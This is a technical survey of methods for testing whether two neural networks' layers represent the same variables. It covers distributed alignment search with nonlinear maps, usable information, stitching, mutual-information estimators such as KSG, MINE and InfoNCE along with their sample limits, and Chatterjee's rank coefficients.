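The standard procedure, distributed alignment search, uses an invertible function called an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, some of which stand for a variable in the algorithm. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies those coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back into ordinary activations and lets the network finish. The score is how often the network's output matches the algorithm's after the same swap.

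Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, a perfect one exists for any network and any algorithm that meet five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
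- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to assign one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare per layer.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the layer's activations identify the input, so the map can calculate the algorithm's variable from them and write the result into one coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can return activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires, since the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist. The map can therefore perform all the computation that the test is meant to find in the network. A second network also fits the definition of an algorithm, so the same problem arises when two networks are compared using unrestricted maps.

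Sutter and colleagues' experiments went beyond the theorem by including language models that cannot solve the task. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. The experiments used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and compared linear alignment maps with nonlinear ones made from small invertible networks.

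Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all the models. The alignment was perfect for untrained models of every size and somewhat worse for the fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million parameters. The largest model started to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned the algorithm with it almost perfectly from the start of training. A model with random weights has no procedure for picking the right name, so the map must have supplied one.

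The nonlinear map failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in its training data, which suggests that it relied on facts about particular names. New sentences with familiar names had not exposed this, so a held-out test is more convincing if its inputs differ in kind from the training inputs.

A perfect map can also exist but be hard to find. In a second task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of vectors were both equal or both unequal. Even the nonlinear maps scored only about 50% for one proposed algorithm, which began by copying the first vector. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, since the activations seemed to contain the vector's identity. A low score under a large function class may therefore mean only that the fitting failed.

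Linear maps did better at telling models apart. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose along with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end of training. But linear maps can mislead too, as *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows with a thought experiment. A language model correctly matches singular and plural verbs to their subjects, and an added neuron records the subject's gender but has no outgoing weights, so it can't affect the output. The test uses a direction halfway between this neuron and the direction that controls the verb's number. The gender neuron is −2 for a man and 2 for a woman, and the number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. Copying the coordinate along this halfway direction from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" moves the number direction from −1 to 1, so the verb becomes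 plural. The test then seems to show that gender controls the verb, which it never does in normal operation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found features of this kind in pretrained models for both verb agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Usable information

If unrestricted functions make every comparison succeed, the function class has to be part of the definition. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, do this for mutual information. They start from a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor f takes a value x and returns a probability for every possible y. The usable conditional entropy is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V can achieve:

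H_V(Y|X) = inf E[−log₂ f[x](y)], over all f in V

Without access to x, the best that a predictor in V can do is H_V(Y). The usable information from X to Y is the improvement that x makes possible:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

The predictors must be able to ignore x, so that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of a fixed size, usable information is proportional to the variance in Y that linear regression explains.

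For example, network A (codes 0 to 3) and network C (the same codes in binary) from the first section both determine the parity of the code, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it. Let V be logistic regression, which adds up weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability. Logistic regression can predict the parity from C as accurately as we like, because C's second neuron is the parity. When it predicts from A, its lowest possible average loss is about 0.85 bits, which leaves only 0.15 bits of usable information.

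Converting A's code into binary therefore raises the usable information from 0.15 bits to 1 bit, whereas no computation on A can increase ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the decrypted text, but a reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it. A deep network also makes information more usable when it turns pixels into features from which a linear classifier can predict the label.

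Unlike ordinary mutual information, usable information also depends on direction. Cryptographers rely on one-way functions, which they believe are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If V contains every function a computer can calculate in a reasonable time, the input of a one-way function has far more usable information about the output than the output has about the input.

V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that its estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, with a constant that grows with the complexity of V. Mutual information has no comparable guarantee for high-dimensional activations.

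### Similarity relative to a function class

Almudévar and Ortega use this theory to define similarity between two representations, Z₁ and Z₂, of the same input X. Without restrictions on the predictors, they call the representations similar if neither adds information about the input to the other:

I(X;Z₂|Z₁) = 0 and I(X;Z₁|Z₂) = 0

For discrete activations in a deterministic network, this condition is the same as mutual determinability. Replacing X with a task's answer Y gives a weaker condition, called functional similarity. The predictors are then restricted to a class V.

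For functional similarity, the restricted version is closely related to stitching, in which a trained connecting layer feeds Z₁ into the second network's later layers. Almudévar and Ortega prove that the usable information about Y that Z₂ adds to Z₁ equals the best stitched network's loss minus the second network's original loss, or zero if stitching lowers the loss. Here the class V consists of the second network's later layers, with or without one of the allowed connecting layers in front.

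Two layers can hold different variables even when stitching adds no loss. Suppose Y is a fair coin toss, and each network holds its own copy of Y that is wrong in an independent 10% of cases. Replacing one copy with the other leaves the loss at 0.47 bits, so stitching is perfect in both directions. Yet the copies disagree 18% of the time, and the second provides 0.21 bits of information about Y beyond what the first provides. This contradicts their proposition that perfect stitching is equivalent to zero conditional information when the predictors are unrestricted. The restricted result avoids this counterexample only because no predictor in V can use both representations at once.

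To compare everything in the two layers, they use reconstruction instead. The score from Z₁ to Z₂ is the share of Z₂'s variance that the best map in V can predict from Z₁:

S(Z₁→Z₂) = 1 − (smallest mean squared error) / Var(Z₂)

This is the R² of regression. The overall score is the lower of the scores in the two directions, so a layer that merely contains the other doesn't count as similar to it. With linear maps, networks A and C score 1 from C to A but 0.5 from A to C, so their overall score is 0.5. Strictly, R² equals a usable conditional information only if V can compute Z₂ exactly from the input, which linear maps usually can't, but it still meaningfully measures how well one layer predicts another. One should calculate it on inputs not used to fit the map.

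Enlarging the class can never lower the score, because the best map in the smaller class is still available. Rotations with rescaling therefore score at least as high as rotations alone, and linear maps with a shift score at least as high as either. If we keep enlarging the class, any two layers that separate all the inputs eventually score 1, so they pass the test trivially. The rule assumes we can find the best map for the whole distribution of inputs. On held-out data, a larger class can score lower because of overfitting.

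Almudévar and Ortega tested these ideas on 58 image classifiers of 14 designs, trained on six datasets, with 12,459 comparisons between layers. The scores rose as the function class grew in every comparison, as the mathematics requires. They also compared the reconstruction score for rotations with rescaling to CKA, RSA and SVCCA, three common scores that compare representations without training a predictor. A straight-line fit gave an R² of 0.937 for CKA, 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. SVCCA may agree less because it discards all but the strongest directions in each layer.

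This is good evidence that CKA and RSA roughly track how well a rotation can map one layer onto another, at least in the networks tested. But Almudévar and Ortega calculated the agreement only for fully connected networks, which account for at most 2,205 of the 12,459 comparisons. The reported counts imply that these 2,205 comparisons came from 25 networks and include each layer compared with itself and every other pair counted twice, which leaves 1,050 distinct pairs of different layers. The counts also imply that each dataset had only one network of each design, so no two networks differed only in their random seed.

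The study was also limited to supervised image classifiers. It included no transformers and never compared a fully connected network with a convolutional one. A high correlation across many pairs doesn't rule out errors on particular pairs. Reconstruction and geometric scores can both miss a variable that accounts for very little of a layer's variance, like the parity in the earlier example with a range of 0 to 100.

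### Is the choice of class arbitrary?

One objection is that a researcher can get almost any answer by choosing the class of functions. Two layers might score 0.4 with rotations, 0.8 with linear maps and 0.99 with a small network, and the definition doesn't specify which score is the "real" similarity. Sutter and colleagues argue that without assuming linearity, we have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

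Researchers also disagree about whether linearity is the right assumption. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a debate in neuroscience, where some think arbitrary linear maps allow too much and others think they are needlessly restrictive. It also cites small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols using clearly nonlinear "onion" representations. A linear test could miss a variable that two such networks share. For pretrained large language models, however, the paper reports no known example of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation.

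Almudévar and Ortega reply that being free to choose the class is useful, because it lets researchers define "similar" to suit their application. Once the class is chosen, I_V and R² can be used to test something definite, such as whether a linear map can predict B from A, and the answer doesn't depend on who asks. The result becomes arbitrary only if someone reports that two networks "learned the same thing" without naming the class.

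This reply is convincing when the application determines the class. Suppose we want to reuse a linear probe that reads a concept from B's activations b as the weighted sum w·b. If b = Ma for some matrix M, then w·b = (Mᵀw)·a, which is a linear probe on A's activations a. Linear maps are therefore the natural class. Rotations would be more suitable for a tool that relies on distances between inputs. A nonlinear map might predict B perfectly without letting us transfer either tool unchanged.

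When the question is whether two networks share a concept at all, with no particular use in mind, it helps to report results for several classes of functions. A successful match using only rotations is stronger evidence of sharing than one that uses a small neural network to map between the two, because rotations are a much more restricted class. For the same reason, if even a well-fitted small network fails to find a match, that is stronger evidence of a difference than a failure with rotations. It also helps to repeat the comparison with an untrained network. If the same class of functions scores just as well there, the original result may reflect only the inputs and the fitted map.

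By that standard, linear maps did well in the Pythia experiments and eight-layer maps did badly, because only the linear score changed with what the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify inferring from this that the models represent information linearly, though the result might suggest it.

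## Estimating mutual information and conditional entropy from activations

To avoid choosing a function class, a researcher could try to estimate H(B|A) or I(A;B) directly from recorded activations. The simplest method is to count how often each value occurs and use the frequencies as probabilities in Shannon's formulas. For most layers, this method gives the same answer for any two networks.

Suppose we run networks A and B on 1,024 inputs, and each network gives every input a different vector. Each vector, and each pair of vectors, occurs once. As with the 100,000 prompts in the previous section, the estimated mutual information is then log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, and the estimate of H(B|A) is zero. These estimates don't show that the networks determine each other, because we would get the same values after shuffling B's vectors so that each of A's vectors is paired with B's vector for some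 other input. When each network gives all n inputs different vectors, the estimated mutual information is always log₂ n, so it depends only on the size of the dataset.

### Binning

Researchers often sort each neuron's activations into bins so that values repeat, then count how many fall into each bin. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals for each neuron, then estimated the mutual information between each layer and the network's input over 4,096 equally likely inputs. In some layers the estimate fell during training, which suggested the network was compressing its input.

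The estimate depends on the number of bins and the range they cover. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) repeated the experiment with 30, 100 and 256 bins and found that the estimates rose with the number of bins. If every layer shares one range, set by the largest activation seen during training, all of a layer's values can land in the lowest bin. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) instead fitted the bins to each layer's own distribution of activations and got significantly different estimates.

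*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* explains that the binned estimates were measuring how tightly the activations cluster. The true value is 12 bits (log₂ 4,096) throughout training, because the layers give every input a different vector, and the estimates approach it as the bins shrink. The fall in the estimates therefore came from the binning. When training pulls inputs of the same class close together, more of them share a bin and the estimate drops. In one experiment, a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal prevented tight clusters from forming. The fall almost disappeared, and the network was as accurate as it was without the penalty (98%, compared with 97%).

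Coarse bins don't help with wide layers. The same paper used only two bins per neuron on a network that classifies handwritten digits, and the estimate stayed near log₂ 10,000, or 13.3 bits, for every layer throughout training. A layer of 128 neurons with two bins each has 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so nearly all of the 10,000 images produced a unique combination.

Even for single neurons, binning can make unrelated variables look related. Two unrelated neurons have zero mutual information. But when it is estimated from 1,024 inputs, with bins that each hold the same number of inputs, the estimate averages about 0.03 bits with 8 bins per neuron, 0.8 bits with 32, and 10 bits with 1,024.

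### A trial with five-bit inputs

In 2022, during a short research sprint under John Wentworth, a team at SERI MATS, a training program for AI alignment researchers, tried to use mutual information to test whether two networks do the same thing internally. The inputs were strings of five bits, so a researcher can run a network on all 32 possible inputs, which removes sampling error.

The team trained 20 small networks to return the first bit of the string, and another 20 to return a random bit that was fixed in advance for each string. They expected the second group to be more alike, because there are many ways to copy a bit but a random table has to be memorized. To compare two layers, they divided the mutual information by the joint entropy, which is the entropy of the pair (A,B):

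I(A;B) / H(A,B)

The joint entropy H(A,B) is the sum of I(A;B), H(A|B) and H(B|A), so the ratio of I(A;B) to H(A,B) is 1 exactly when each layer determines the other. For the small networks in the first section, this ratio is 1 for A and C and 0.5 for A and B.

The results were inconclusive. The random-label networks may have shared slightly more information in their final layers, but the plots were messy, and the team thought they were, if anything, weak evidence against their theory. They blamed the experiment more than the theory, because they had tested a proxy for the theory using a proxy for its prediction, without first working out what the results should look like. Their overall score, an average over all pairs of layers, was not highest when they compared a network with itself.

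They also counted two activation vectors as equal if they differed by less than 0.00001 per neuron on average. This choice could easily have changed the results. A trained output neuron might give 0.9991 for one string and 0.9993 for another, both of which mean "1". Their tolerance treats these as different values, so an output that encodes a one-bit answer could have an entropy of up to 5 bits, compared with about 1 bit at a tolerance of 0.01. With the stricter tolerance, any two layers that separate all 32 strings have a ratio of 1, even if the networks are untrained.

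### Nearest neighbors, critics and compressed codes

More sophisticated estimators use the distances between activations, so they don't need exact repeats. The best-known is KSG, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, describe how it works:

1. Join each input's activations in the two networks into a single point.
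2. Find the point's k nearest neighbors, where k is a small number such as 3, and draw the smallest box around the point that contains them.
3. Count the inputs that fall within the box's range in network A, ignoring B. Call this n_A. Count n_B in the same way.
4. Average over all N inputs:

I(A;B) ≈ ψ(N) + ψ(k) − 1/k − average of [ψ(n_A) + ψ(n_B)]

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers, so the result is in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the networks are unrelated, many inputs that are close together in A are far apart in B, so the counts are large and the estimate is near zero. If each network determines the other smoothly, the same inputs are close together in both, and the counts are close to k.

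The counts can't fall below k, so the estimate has a ceiling. With 1,024 inputs and k = 3, the ceiling is 8.2 bits, even when a network is compared with an exact copy of itself. Gao and colleagues prove that the number of samples KSG needs grows exponentially with the true mutual information. KSG assumes that points are spread evenly inside each box, but when one variable nearly determines the other, the points lie along a thin diagonal and most of the box is empty.

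One proposed correction to the KSG estimate fits a rotated box to each point's nearest neighbors. In tests with 5,000 samples of noisy functions, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, while the KSG estimate leveled off. But the box has zero volume when there are fewer neighbors than dimensions, so the correction isn't practical for two layers with hundreds of neurons each.

A second family of estimators trains another neural network, called a critic, to tell real pairs of activations from shuffled ones. The critic gives each pair a score T(a,b). For any critic,

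I(A;B) ≥ E_real[T(a,b)] − log E_shuffled[e^T(a,b)]

where the two averages are over real and shuffled pairs. MINE, one of the first such methods, trains the critic to make the right side as large as possible. With a perfect critic, the two sides are equal. The problem is the second average, because a few rare shuffled pairs with very high scores can dominate it. A finite sample may miss them, so the estimate varies a lot and can end up above the true value. SMILE, a variant of MINE, reduces the variance by capping the scores, but it tends to overshoot when the true value is high.

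InfoNCE turns the problem into a multiple-choice test. The critic receives one of A's vectors and K of B's vectors, only one of which comes from the same input:

I(A;B) ≥ average of log [ e^T(aᵢ,bᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(aᵢ,bⱼ)) ]

The InfoNCE estimate of mutual information can't exceed log K, where K is the batch size, because that is the score of a critic that always picks the right partner with complete confidence. With the common batch size of 128, the maximum is 7 bits. InfoNCE is more stable than MINE, but it underestimates mutual information above that maximum.

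The third approach, latent MI, compresses the activations before estimating their mutual information. In *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) train one encoder for each variable, which reduces it to a code of 8 numbers. For each code, they train one decoder to reconstruct the original variable and another to reconstruct the other variable, because a code trained only to reconstruct A might omit a minor feature that is the only thing A shares with B. They train the encoders on half of the data and apply KSG to the codes of the other half, so that overfitting can't create a false relationship. Compression can't add mutual information, but it loses any dependence that doesn't fit in 8 numbers. Gowri and colleagues acknowledge that latent MI also fails, as KSG does, on variables that nearly determine each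 other.

### How much information a sample can certify

The ceilings on KSG and InfoNCE are special cases of a more general limit, which McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose a method estimates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time for every distribution. Then for N ≥ 50, the bound exceeds 2 ln N + 5 nats at most 4% of the time, on any distribution. This limit is about 27 bits for 1,024 inputs and 47 bits for a million, and certifying 100 bits would take around 90 trillion inputs.

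The proof uses the birthday paradox. If we draw N samples from a set of values much larger than N², probably none of them will repeat. A sample without repeats looks the same whether the variable has a few hundred times N² possible values or infinitely many. In the first case, the entropy is only about 2 ln N plus a constant, so no method can guarantee an entropy higher than that. Mutual information can't exceed entropy, so the same limit applies to it.

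The 2018 paper that introduced MINE included a theorem that seemed to contradict this, because the number of samples it required did not grow exponentially. McAllester and Stratos traced the discrepancy to a mistake in the theorem's proof, which applied an inequality for bounded variables to the exponential of a bounded variable without adjusting the bound.

This limit is a serious problem for testing whether A determines B. For discrete variables, A determines B only if I(A;B) equals H(B), and H(B) is large for any detailed representation. If B has 100 independent neurons, each rounded to eight levels, its entropy is 300 bits. To show that A determines B, we would have to distinguish 300 bits of mutual information from 290, but we can't certify even 50 bits from a million inputs. InfoNCE with a batch of 128 would give about 7 bits both for a network that determines all of B and for one that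 shares only 10 of the 300 bits.

The limit applies only to methods that make no assumptions about the distribution. If A and B are jointly Gaussian, for example, one can calculate their mutual information from their correlations, however large the mutual information is. Another option is to add noise to the network, but this can require a lot of data. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* gives an estimator with proven error bounds for networks with Gaussian noise added to every neuron. For a network with at most 10 neurons per hidden layer, guaranteeing an error below about 0.8 nats would have taken 4 billion samples. In practice 4 million were enough, but the bound on the error grows exponentially with layer width.

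### Tests with known answers

Since none of these methods works for every distribution, researchers test them on data where they know the true value. Gowri and colleagues generated pairs of Gaussian variables with 10 to 5,000 dimensions, with one to nine dimensions correlated between the two variables. The true mutual information was between 0 and 2 bits, and each estimate used 2,000 samples. KSG, MINE and InfoNCE failed almost completely above 100 dimensions. Latent MI remained stable up to 5,000 dimensions, although it became less accurate as the number of correlated dimensions grew.

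They also measured how many samples each method needed to estimate 1 bit of mutual information to within 0.1 bits when only one dimension was correlated. Even with 10,000 samples, KSG failed at 13 dimensions and above, MINE at 25 and above, and InfoNCE at 37 and above. Latent MI never needed more than 4,000 samples, but they tested only up to 50 dimensions. Latent MI lost its advantage when every dimension was correlated.

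Another of their tests used real neural network activations, 1,024-dimensional representations of proteins from a protein language model. They paired these so that only a yes-or-no label linked the two sides, with a true mutual information between 0 and 1 bit. With about 4,400 samples, MINE and InfoNCE nearly always failed to detect anything. KSG ranked the datasets well but underestimated the mutual information, by a different amount than for pairs of digit images. So even a comparison such as "A shares more with B than with C" can be wrong if the estimator's bias differs between the two pairs. Latent MI was close to the true value on both kinds of data.

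Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, show that critics can also work on wide data with precautions. A critic that trains for too long memorizes its training pairs, so the estimate on those pairs keeps rising while the estimate on new pairs collapses. They therefore stop training when the estimate on new pairs peaks, and report the estimate on the training pairs at that point. They then split the data into 2 equal parts, then 3, and so on up to 10, and repeat the estimate on each part. If the average estimate changes roughly linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to an infinite sample. Otherwise, they report that the estimation failed. They also enlarge the critic's internal code until the estimate stops rising.

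Their synthetic data came from a few hidden variables that a fixed random network expanded to 500 dimensions. They also used pairs of noisy digit images that had only the digit's label in common. These are the results with InfoNCE:

| Data | Dimensions | Hidden variables | Samples | True value (bits) | Estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 10 | 256 | 4 | 4.12 ± 0.23 |
| Synthetic | 500 | 10 | 16,384 | 4 | 3.71 ± 0.12 |
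| Synthetic | 500 | 100 | about 100,000 | 4 | well below 4 |
| Synthetic | 500 | 500 | about 100,000 | 4 | no meaningful amount |
| Digit images | 784 | not known | 16,384 | 3.3 | 3.13 ± 0.12 |

The error was only 0.12 bits with 256 samples of 500-dimensional data. But accuracy depends far more on the number of hidden variables than on the number of recorded dimensions, and we usually don't know how many variables two networks share. The second row shows that an estimate can pass the consistency checks and still be more than two error bars too low. Abdelaleem and colleagues attribute this to the fixed batch size.

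Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality*, estimate how many variables two sets of measurements share by finding the code with the fewest dimensions that preserves the mutual information between them. The usual InfoNCE critic, which encodes each set separately and takes the dot product of the codes, overestimates this number. It needed five dimensions for data with four shared Gaussian variables, and many more than one for a single shared variable whose values formed clusters. Replacing the dot product with a small neural network gave the correct number in both cases.

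This improved critic also makes it possible to estimate the number from a single large code. They calculate the singular values σ of the cross-covariance between the two sides' codes, which measure how strongly the codes vary together along each direction, and then

d = (Σσ)² / Σσ²

Four equal values and many zeros give d = 4. On 500-dimensional data with 2 bits of mutual information, about 1,000 samples were enough to estimate d correctly. In a separate test, adding noise to the measurements lowered the estimated mutual information but didn't change the estimated number of variables. This makes d attractive for comparing networks, but it doesn't show that one layer determines the other, because two layers could share four variables while each also contains dozens that the other lacks.

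In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict mutual information directly from a dataset. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic datasets with 10 to 500 samples, 2 to 32 dimensions and true mutual information from 0 to 40. On test sets of 300 to 500 samples from families of distributions seen in training, its mean squared error was 0.28, compared with 27 for KSG, 30 for latent MI and 32 for InfoNCE. On unfamiliar families, MIST's mean squared error rose to 8.8 (a typical error of about 3), while those of the other three methods were between 43 and 50.

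McAllester and Stratos's limit for 500 samples is about 17 nats, so MIST can only predict values near 40 by relying on what it learned about the training distributions. This may be why it does much worse on unfamiliar distributions. It also can't predict values outside the range it was trained on, and it fails some basic consistency checks, such as one based on the rule that processing a variable can't add information. Gritsai and colleagues recommend reducing data to fewer than 32 dimensions before using MIST.

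Latent MI's poor score here doesn't contradict Gowri and colleagues' results, because their data had low mutual information, few shared dimensions and thousands of samples, while the MIST tests had at most 500 samples and often high mutual information. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbor, critic-based and generative estimators on a wider range of data and found that each class did best on some kinds of data.

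Layers in large language models have more dimensions than most of these test data. Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi (2026), in *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?*, tested three types of estimator on synthetic data with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions, the widths of two protein language models, using 7,352 training samples. The estimates were stable when they retrained the critics, and were higher for stronger signals. But all three types recovered much less information than the data contained. When the researchers gave a critic the direction containing the signal, it recovered 98.7% of the information at the smaller width and 93.3% at the larger one. This also reduced the critic's input to one dimension, so the experiment can't separate the effect of width from the difficulty of finding the signal.

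They started this audit because one of their own results did not replicate. They had used critics to test whether the later layers of a protein language model lose information about complex interactions between mutations. The first run gave a difference of −0.107, while a second run with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017. The second result ranged from −0.011 to +0.015 depending on how they paired the samples for evaluation, so even its sign was uncertain. In one case, rerunning the same critic with the same seed on two different machines gave estimates of −0.064 and +0.623.

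### Bounding conditional entropy from above

Shuffling the pairs, as in the first example, is a good check against false positives. Gowri and colleagues estimated about 2.8 bits of mutual information between a protein language model's representations of ligands and their receptors, and close to zero after shuffling. But shuffling can't reveal an estimate that is too low, which is the usual error when the variables are closely related. To check for underestimation, one can compare a layer with a rotated copy of itself. The two determine each other, so the result is the highest score the method could give for that layer and sample size.

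When variables have few values, we can test whether A determines B despite McAllester and Stratos's limit. Their theorem rules out large guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information, but the test only needs a small upper bound on H(B|A). We can estimate this bound by training a predictor of B from A and measuring its average log loss on new inputs, as in the redundancy test for natural latents.

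For example, suppose R is one neuron of network B, rounded to four levels, and a predictor that uses A's activations has an average loss of 0.1 bits on 10,000 new inputs. If the predictor never gives any level a probability below 1%, its loss on a single input is at most about 6.6 bits, so a few unlucky inputs can't change the average much. Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded variables then shows with 99% confidence that H(R|A) is at most about 0.2 bits. This bound doesn't depend on the width of A. It is evidence that A determines R only if R has substantial entropy of its own, because a neuron that is always at the same level is a function of any network's activations.

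McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information in a similar way, by training one predictor of B without A and another with A, then subtracting the second loss from the first. In their synthetic experiments, this was more accurate than the critic-based bounds. However, the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and it can be too high if the predictor without A is further from optimal than the other.

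## Rank and neighbour statistics that test for a functional relation

Some statistics test whether B is a function of A without training a predictor. They take inputs that are close together in A and check whether those inputs are also close together in B. Because these statistics compare different inputs, a layer can't pass just by giving every input its own vector, as it can when we estimate mutual information by counting.

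### Chatterjee's coefficient

The simplest of these statistics compares two single numbers, X and Y, such as one neuron from each network. Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, sorts the n inputs by X and writes r(i) for the rank of Y at the i-th input in that order. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

ξₙ(X,Y) = 1 − 3 Σ |r(i+1) − r(i)| / (n² − 1)

where the sum runs over the n − 1 pairs of adjacent inputs. If X and Y are unrelated, the ranks of Y come in random order, and adjacent inputs differ by (n + 1)/3 ranks on average. The coefficient is one minus the ratio of the observed average jump to this random average. It is therefore about 0 for unrelated variables and close to 1 when Y changes little from one input to the next.

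As n grows, ξₙ approaches the limit

ξ(X,Y) = ∫ Var(P(Y ≥ t|X)) dμ(t) / ∫ Var(1{Y ≥ t}) dμ(t)

where μ is the distribution of Y, and 1{Y ≥ t} is 1 if Y is at least t and 0 otherwise. For each threshold t, the numerator measures how much X tells us about whether Y reaches t. Chatterjee proved that ξ equals 0 exactly when the two variables are independent, and equals 1 exactly when Y is a function of X. The only condition is that Y is not constant.

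For example, let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X². The Pearson correlation, which measures straight-line relationships, is 0 because the falling half of the curve cancels the rising half. But Y is a function of X, so ξ(X,Y) = 1.

To find ξ(Y,X), we sort the inputs by Y. Adjacent inputs then have almost the same distance from zero, but X has opposite signs in half of the pairs. In those pairs, the ranks of X differ by about n|X|, which averages n/2. The average jump over all pairs is therefore n/4, compared with n/3 for unrelated variables, so ξ(Y,X) = 1 − (1/4)/(1/3) = 1/4. The two scores show that X determines Y but Y does not determine X.

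The coefficient can also distinguish a shared category from a full functional relation. Chatterjee drew 200 points from two round clusters, so that knowing X identified Y's cluster but gave no other information about Y. The maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable by transforming X and Y separately, was 0.99, while ξₙ was 0.48. Two neurons that separate the same two classes but otherwise vary independently would produce similar data.

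A high coefficient can still come from an uninteresting function. Chatterjee applied it to Francis Galton's 1875 measurements of 700 pairs of mother and daughter pea plants. The coefficient was about 0.11 for daughter size as a function of mother size, but 0.92 in the other direction. The second value is high because the decimals in a daughter's size help identify the mother's size. For example, every daughter size ending in .77 belongs to a mother of size 15, and every one ending in .92 to a mother of size 17. Chatterjee suspects a quirk in the data collection or recording.

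### From single neurons to layers

A layer has no natural order to sort by, so Azadkia and Chatterjee (2019), in *A simple measure of conditional dependence*, replaced the next input in the sorted list with the nearest neighbor. Let X now be a vector, such as a whole layer of network A, and let N(i) be the input whose vector is closest to that of input i. If R(i) is the rank of Y at input i, the coefficient without ties is

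Tₙ = 6 Σ min(R(i), R(N(i))) / (n² − 1) − (2n + 1)/(n − 1)

The limit of Azadkia and Chatterjee's coefficient is 0 only if X and Y are independent and 1 only if Y is a function of X. They also define a conditional version, which measures how much a second set of variables adds to the first in predicting Y. They use it to select predictors one at a time, and the same procedure could find a few neurons in A that together determine a neuron in B.

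Y is still a single number, so to compare two layers one would calculate the coefficient for each neuron in B. This is enough to test for exact determination, because A determines B if it determines every neuron in B. *A multivariate extension of Azadkia-Chatterjee's rank coefficient* (2025) generalizes the coefficient to a Y with several coordinates.

The main difficulty is the number of dimensions. The formula treats the nearest neighbor as if it had the same X, but in high dimensions it may be far away. Y then varies more between neighbors than it would at a fixed X, which usually makes the score too low. Azadkia, Chen and Han (2025), in *Bias correction for Chatterjee's graph-based correlation coefficient*, show that under smoothness conditions this bias shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/d), where n is the number of inputs and d is the number of dimensions. Beyond three dimensions, the bias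 can shrink more slowly than the random error. At this rate, halving the bias takes 32 times as many inputs in 10 dimensions, and about 10¹⁵ times as many in 100.

In simulations by Azadkia and colleagues, Y depended on only one of X's coordinates, with a correlation of 0.9, and the true coefficient was about 0.58. With 900 samples, the typical error was 0.02 when X had two coordinates and 0.15 when it had ten. In ten dimensions, the nominal 95% confidence interval almost never contained the true value. Their proposed correction, which estimates the bias by regression on polynomials of degree two, cut the error to 0.035 and raised the interval's coverage to 94%. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, a full polynomial of that degree has about 500,000 terms, so the correction would be hard to apply without first reducing the dimension.

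When the variables are unrelated, the score varies little by chance. Han and Huang (2022), in *Azadkia-Chatterjee's correlation coefficient adapts to manifold data*, calculated this variation for vectors that lie on a smooth surface inside a larger space. The variance depends on the dimension of the surface, not on the number of recorded coordinates. For 1,000 inputs, their formula gives a standard deviation of 0.033 on a one-dimensional curve and 0.038 on a ten-dimensional surface. A score of 0.3 would therefore be strong evidence of some dependence even in a wide layer, but a score near zero might not mean the variables are unrelated, because distant neighbours can also lower the score.

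A literature search found no study that used either coefficient to compare the activations of two networks.

### Relationships the coefficients miss

Chatterjee's coefficient is also poor at detecting weak, smooth relationships. *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (Shi, Drton and Han, 2020) compares the coefficient with three older rank tests on relationships that get weaker as the sample grows. The older tests detect relationships within a constant factor of the weakest that any test can detect, while Chatterjee's test needs stronger ones. *Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for more general weak relationships.

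In small samples, the nearest-neighbor coefficient can detect a relationship much less often than distance correlation, an older measure based on the distances between points. In one of Han and Huang's simulations, Y was a noisy linear function of X with a correlation of about 0.28. With 100 points per sample and a 5% false-positive rate, the nearest-neighbor coefficient detected the relationship in 7% of samples, compared with 77% for distance correlation.

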